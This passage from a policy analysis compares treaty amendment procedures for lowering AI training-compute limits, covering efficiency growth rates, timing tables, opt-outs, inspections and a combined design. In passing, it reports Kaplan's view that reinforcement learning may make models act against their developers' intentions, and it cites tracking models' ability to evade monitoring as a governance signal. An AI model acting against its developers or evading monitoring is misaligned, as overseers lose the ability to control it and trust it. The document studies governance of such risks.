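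Finke borrows the idea of agreeing in two stages from the ozone treaties. The 1985 ozone convention committed states to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI develops faster, Finke would put the limits in the first stage and leave only the conditions for relaxing them for the second. Finke does not discuss adjustments. Scher and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol only as an example of a treaty that led Congress to restrict American industry. Their closest model for updates is the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they suggest that its separate procedure for technical changes could be added to their draft.

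The web version copies that procedure's 90-day period of silence almost word for word, but applies it to amendments generally. It leaves out the vote that settled the Novichok objections, so a single rejection seems to defeat an amendment. This doesn't affect the compute limits, because the council can change them without an amendment.

The drafts could have filled some of their gaps by copying more from the older treaties, such as the IMO's blocking minority and the Montreal Protocol's scientific assessment. The MIRI versions also lack a lead-in period.

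### Lowering a limit and raising it

Each MIRI version applies the same voting rule whether the council lowers a limit or raises it, although a mistaken increase is harder to undo. If the council lowers a limit without good reason, developers lose time and the public loses the benefits of the models they would have trained, but the council can restore the old limit. If it raises a limit by mistake, somebody may train a dangerous model before the council corrects the error, and restoring the limit will not remove that model.

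As worded, the emergency power also covers both raising and lowering limits, and thirty days at a higher limit could be long enough to do lasting harm. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, about 3,900 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in thirty days. The largest data centres have the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s.

A limit that stays the same becomes outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues value the consensus requirement because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes the limits hard to lower, so a deadlock would gradually weaken them without a vote. Their draft tries to slow this by restricting research on more efficient training, but compliance would be difficult to verify.

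In the web version, ten of the fifteen council members must agree before one medical model can exceed the limit, but eight can raise the limit for every model if the Director-General proposes it. This is probably an oversight.

A treaty could instead let a simple majority lower a limit, but require a larger majority and published safety evidence to raise it. Miotti's draft is a little like this, because the future agency would need "compelling evidence" that it could build advanced AI safely before lifting the ban. States with large AI companies would have good reason to resist a limit that was easy to lower but hard to raise. They might accept one if the treaty also set a floor that the council could not go below without a full amendment.

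## One AI rule change timed under each procedure

Suppose an AI agreement in force bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Evidence then accumulates that models below this limit can be dangerous, and a party proposes lowering it to 10^24. The new limit would ban training runs that the old one allowed, such as those for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

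The table applies each procedure's usual timetable to this proposal. The ratification figures add six months of circulation to the time taken by the four ozone amendments of the 1990s, which needed only 20 ratifications each. For the chemical weapons list, adoption means the day the parties' approval becomes final.

| Procedure | Months from proposal | Months from adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | 25 to 33 | 19 to 27 |
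| MARPOL tacit acceptance | 22 | 16 |
| ICAO standard, ordinary | About 32 | 8 |
| ICAO standard, urgent | 3, plus drafting | 3 |
| Montreal adjustment | 14 | 8 |
| Chemical weapons list, no objection | 12 | 6 |
| Chemical weapons list, one objection | 20 | 6 |
| International Health Regulations | 16 | 12 |
| Thirty-day emergency order | Same day | Same day |

An ordinary ICAO standard is among the quickest when timed from adoption but among the slowest when timed from proposal, because experts typically spend two years preparing it. A change to one number should need much less drafting. The parties could also cut the Montreal figure to a little over six months from proposal, and the uncontested chemical weapons figure to four or five months, without changing either treaty. The MARPOL and Health Regulations figures are already the legal minimum.

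All the figures assume that the proposal meets the deadline for the next meeting and passes there.

### What the delay costs

While governments wait, developers learn to get more capability from each operation. This gain can be measured as effective training, the compute a developer would have needed to build an equally capable model with the methods available on the day of the proposal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a fixed limit allows 6^(t/12) times as much effective training after t months. The table repeats the calculation at threefold a year, which is closer to several other estimates.

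| Months | Growth at sixfold a year | Growth at threefold a year | Procedure that takes about this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Emergency order, until it lapses |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | Fastest Montreal adjustment |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | Chemical weapons list, no objection |
| 16 | 11 | 4.3 | Health Regulations |
| 22 | 27 | 7.5 | MARPOL |
| 24 | 36 | 9 | SOLAS |

Better methods would offset the proposed tenfold cut in a little over 15 months at the sixfold annual rate, and in about 25 months at the threefold rate. At the sixfold rate, if the cut took 16 months to take effect, as under the Health Regulations, developers could do slightly more effective training on its first day than when the party proposed it. Under MARPOL's timetable, they could do 2.7 times as much. Under the chemical weapons procedure, they could do about 60 percent as much, so the cut would still reduce effective training.

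A late cut is still worth making, since developers could otherwise use ten times as much compute. But for the new limit to be as strict after 22 months as 10^24 FLOP was on the day of the proposal, the parties would have to propose about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming the faster rate. Few governments would accept a limit that low based on a forecast.

The calculation assumes that efficiency grows steadily, that the rate holds for training runs of this size, and that developers use the best methods and train right up to the limit. It also assumes that the limit does not slow research, although it might, because researchers test new methods by training models. Finke nevertheless expects AI to keep improving through better data and algorithms under a limit lower than today's usual training runs.

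Even a fixed limit on training compute removes one source of growth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has grown two- to sixfold. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency grows sixfold, effective training compute grows thirtyfold a year without a limit and sixfold with one.

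### How reliable the growth rates are

Ho and colleagues put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them shows how much capability rises with compute alone. Improvement in the leading models beyond what added compute explains presumably came from better algorithms and data.

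The result depends heavily on the model family. The first two Llama generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, developers would need seven months to make up for a tenfold cut.

Other methods give slower rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. It also cites an estimate of 3.22-fold a year, based on the falling price of running models. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

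The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a real gap of this kind. It estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold over about a decade, but the gain could be only twentyfold for a run of 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern continues, a lower limit will become outdated more slowly than a higher one. Most of the gain came from two changes, the larger of which was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and future progress may be just as uneven.

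Progress may also have sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

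That does not mean efficiency is growing seven times faster, because larger training runs also reduce loss. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that measures of capability have not accelerated to the same extent. Sixfold a year is a reasonable figure for planning, but a treaty should not depend on that figure being right.

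### Whether compute is the right quantity to limit

In December 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

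*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models. He said Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. The company had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed California's law. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

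A ban above 10^24 FLOP would be far stricter than these oversight thresholds. Most of the new Claude models would probably still exceed it. But the ban would weaken over time as the compute needed to match a given model falls. A developer could match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today with 10^24 in about two and a half years if that compute falls sixfold a year, or in a little over four years if it falls threefold. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and even at the threefold rate a developer could now match it with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the proposed limit.

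In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, because unmonitored chips could become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, but perhaps not the strongest. Nesov guessed that matching one of the strongest would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the latest methods. If that is right, compute limits still work for now, but the parties have less time to agree on them.

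Unlike a compute limit, Pachocki's alternative, a limit on pretraining loss, would not become outdated as pretraining improved, because loss measures the result of pretraining. In 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks for rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models act against their developers' intentions.

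A compute limit that covers both stages would apply to reinforcement learning, so developers would have no reason to favour it. Inspectors can also compare a company's stated compute with its chips and electricity use.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of its compute that a company spends on research to make AI more capable. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The cap would slow the research that makes a training limit outdated. But auditors would have to distinguish this research from safety research, and the same experiment can serve both.

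Compute is probably still the best number to write into a treaty, provided the parties use other evidence to decide when to change it. Kaplan suggests tracking what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

### Which states can opt out

An amendment procedure for AI has to account for four things: one holdout may defeat the limit's purpose, a few states matter much more than the rest, someone has to check compliance, and companies need time to adjust. The procedures differ most in how they treat holdouts.

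| Procedure | Can a state keep the old limit and stay in? | Who can stop the change for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Yes, by not ratifying | Enough states that do not ratify |
| MARPOL | Yes, by objecting | A third of the parties, or parties with half the tonnage |
| ICAO standard | Yes, by notifying a difference | A majority of states |
| Montreal adjustment | No | More than a third of those voting, or half of either bloc |
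| Chemical weapons list | No | More than a third of those voting, after an objection |
| Health Regulations | Yes, by rejecting the change | Half of those voting |
| Emergency order | No | The council, by not confirming it |

An opt-out by the United States or China would defeat the limit. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

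Fewer states matter for a limit of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^24. A thirty-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,900 H100 chips, which would cost around $120 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give ($500,000 for 16 H100s). Many governments could afford that, and a company from a country that accepted the limit could rent the chips in a country that did not.

Opt-outs are therefore tolerable for states with no large clusters of AI chips, if the agreement also controls chip exports and covers the parties' companies wherever they train. They are also tolerable when the parties raise a limit, as long as a state that keeps the stricter limit can apply it only to its own developers and cannot hold the other parties to it. They are not tolerable for any state that hosts large clusters, or for rules on how to count compute, because a state that left part of the training out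 of its count would in effect have a higher limit.

Only the Montreal, chemical weapons and emergency procedures meet this test as they stand. The MARPOL and ICAO procedures would meet it if the drafters excluded compute limits from the right to object or differ. But the United States and China would be unlikely to accept any of these procedures without a veto, and with a veto, a cut could pass only if both wanted it.

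### Inspections and lead time

A new limit can also take effect before inspectors are able to verify it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that, as algorithms and chips improve, inspectors must monitor more compute to detect training to the same level of capability. It estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.3-fold, which together cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of almost four each year.

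A cut from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP has a similar effect, because a cluster a tenth of the size can then break the limit in the same time. If inspections covered only clusters that could quickly reach 10^25 FLOP, the new limit would immediately apply to uninspected sites. The drafters could avoid this by requiring monitoring of much smaller clusters from the start. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At the speed they assume, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

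Companies need less time to adjust than most of the treaties allow. The LessWrong user gw writes that outsiders usually estimate the largest training runs at three to four months. A delay of that length before a new rule takes effect would let developers finish runs already under way. MARPOL's 16 months would also let them plan, start and finish several new ones. Data centres can take longer to build, and Finke gives a build time of twelve months for the fastest gigawatt-scale one planned. But a data centre built for training can also run finished models for customers, so lowering the limit would not make it worthless.

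Any delay before a new limit takes effect encourages developers to start large training runs before the deadline. The agreement could instead ban new runs above the limit from the day of the vote and give runs already under way a fixed period to finish under inspection.

### A limit that falls by formula

The parties could also agree in advance that the limit will fall automatically. For example, a limit that started at 10^25 FLOP and fell threefold a year, or almost 9 percent a month, would reach 10^24 after about 25 months. At sixfold a year, or 14 percent a month, it would take a little over 15 months.

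The Montreal Protocol's phase-out schedules also apply without further votes. A parliament that approved such a formula could see every future limit before it voted, which answers much of the objection that fast procedures bind states to changes they never accepted. Deadlock would also no longer keep the limit where it is, because the limit would continue to fall without a new agreement.

The risk is that the parties choose the wrong rate. The table shows how much effective training each limit would allow after two years, compared with a starting value of 1.

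| Actual growth in efficiency | Fixed limit | Formula at threefold a year | Formula at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Threefold a year | 9 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sixfold a year | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| Fiftyfold a year | 2,500 | 280 | 69 |

A threefold formula looks like the better choice for a first agreement. It stays proportionally closer to the original level than a fixed limit does whenever efficiency grows faster than about 1.7-fold a year, and nearly all the estimates are above that. If the true rate is sixfold, the formula is four times too loose after two years, which the parties could correct by a vote. A sixfold formula would be much harsher if progress slowed, and developers would then have a strong case for abandoning it.

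The evidence is too noisy for the formula to correct itself automatically when progress speeds up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but when the pace had not changed, their method raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. Such an alarm could reasonably trigger an expert review or a vote, but should not change the limit by itself.

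A formula also needs a floor. A limit of 10^25 that fell sixfold a year would reach 10^22 in under four years, and would then stop small companies and university researchers from training models that nobody considers dangerous.

### A combined design

An agreement could use a different procedure for each kind of change. States would apply the first text provisionally from signature, with a starting limit of 10^25 FLOP and inspections of much smaller clusters. The United States and China would both have to take part, and any state would have to give at least six months' notice before it could stop applying it. Provisional application would also cover the update clauses, so the parties could lower the limit before their parliaments finished ratifying.

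An adjustment clause would cover changes to numbers in the agreement. The agreement's technical body would publish its evidence with a proposal, a council would vote within 30 days, and the new limit would bind every party 60 days later. A cut would therefore take effect three months after it was proposed. In that time, effective training would grow about 1.6-fold at the faster rate and 1.3-fold at the slower one. Between votes, the limit would fall by two-thirds each year until it reached a floor set in the treaty. Raising the limit would require a larger majority and published safety tests.

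A list would define which techniques count towards the limit, including reinforcement learning, generating training data with another model, and distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because much of these models' ability may come from compute used on other models. A limit that ignored that compute would be easy to evade. New entries would take effect after a short period without objections, and one objection would force a vote at a special session within 30 days.

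In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limit by up to a factor of ten. Developers would have to pause runs above the new limit but would not be in breach for having started them. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the council confirmed it, and the technical body could not issue it again on the same evidence.

| Day | Cut from 10^25 to 10^24 in an emergency |
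|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect, and the technical body files a proposal for a permanent cut |
| 30 | The council confirms the order and adopts the adjustment, or the old limit returns |
| 90 | The adjustment replaces the order |

National law could still be slower than this, unless it adopts the international limit automatically or lets a regulator issue a temporary rule.

The design also cannot overcome a veto. If the United States or China refused to confirm the order, the limit would return on day 30 to whatever the formula then allowed. Without further votes, it would not reach 10^24 FLOP until about 25 months after the formula began.
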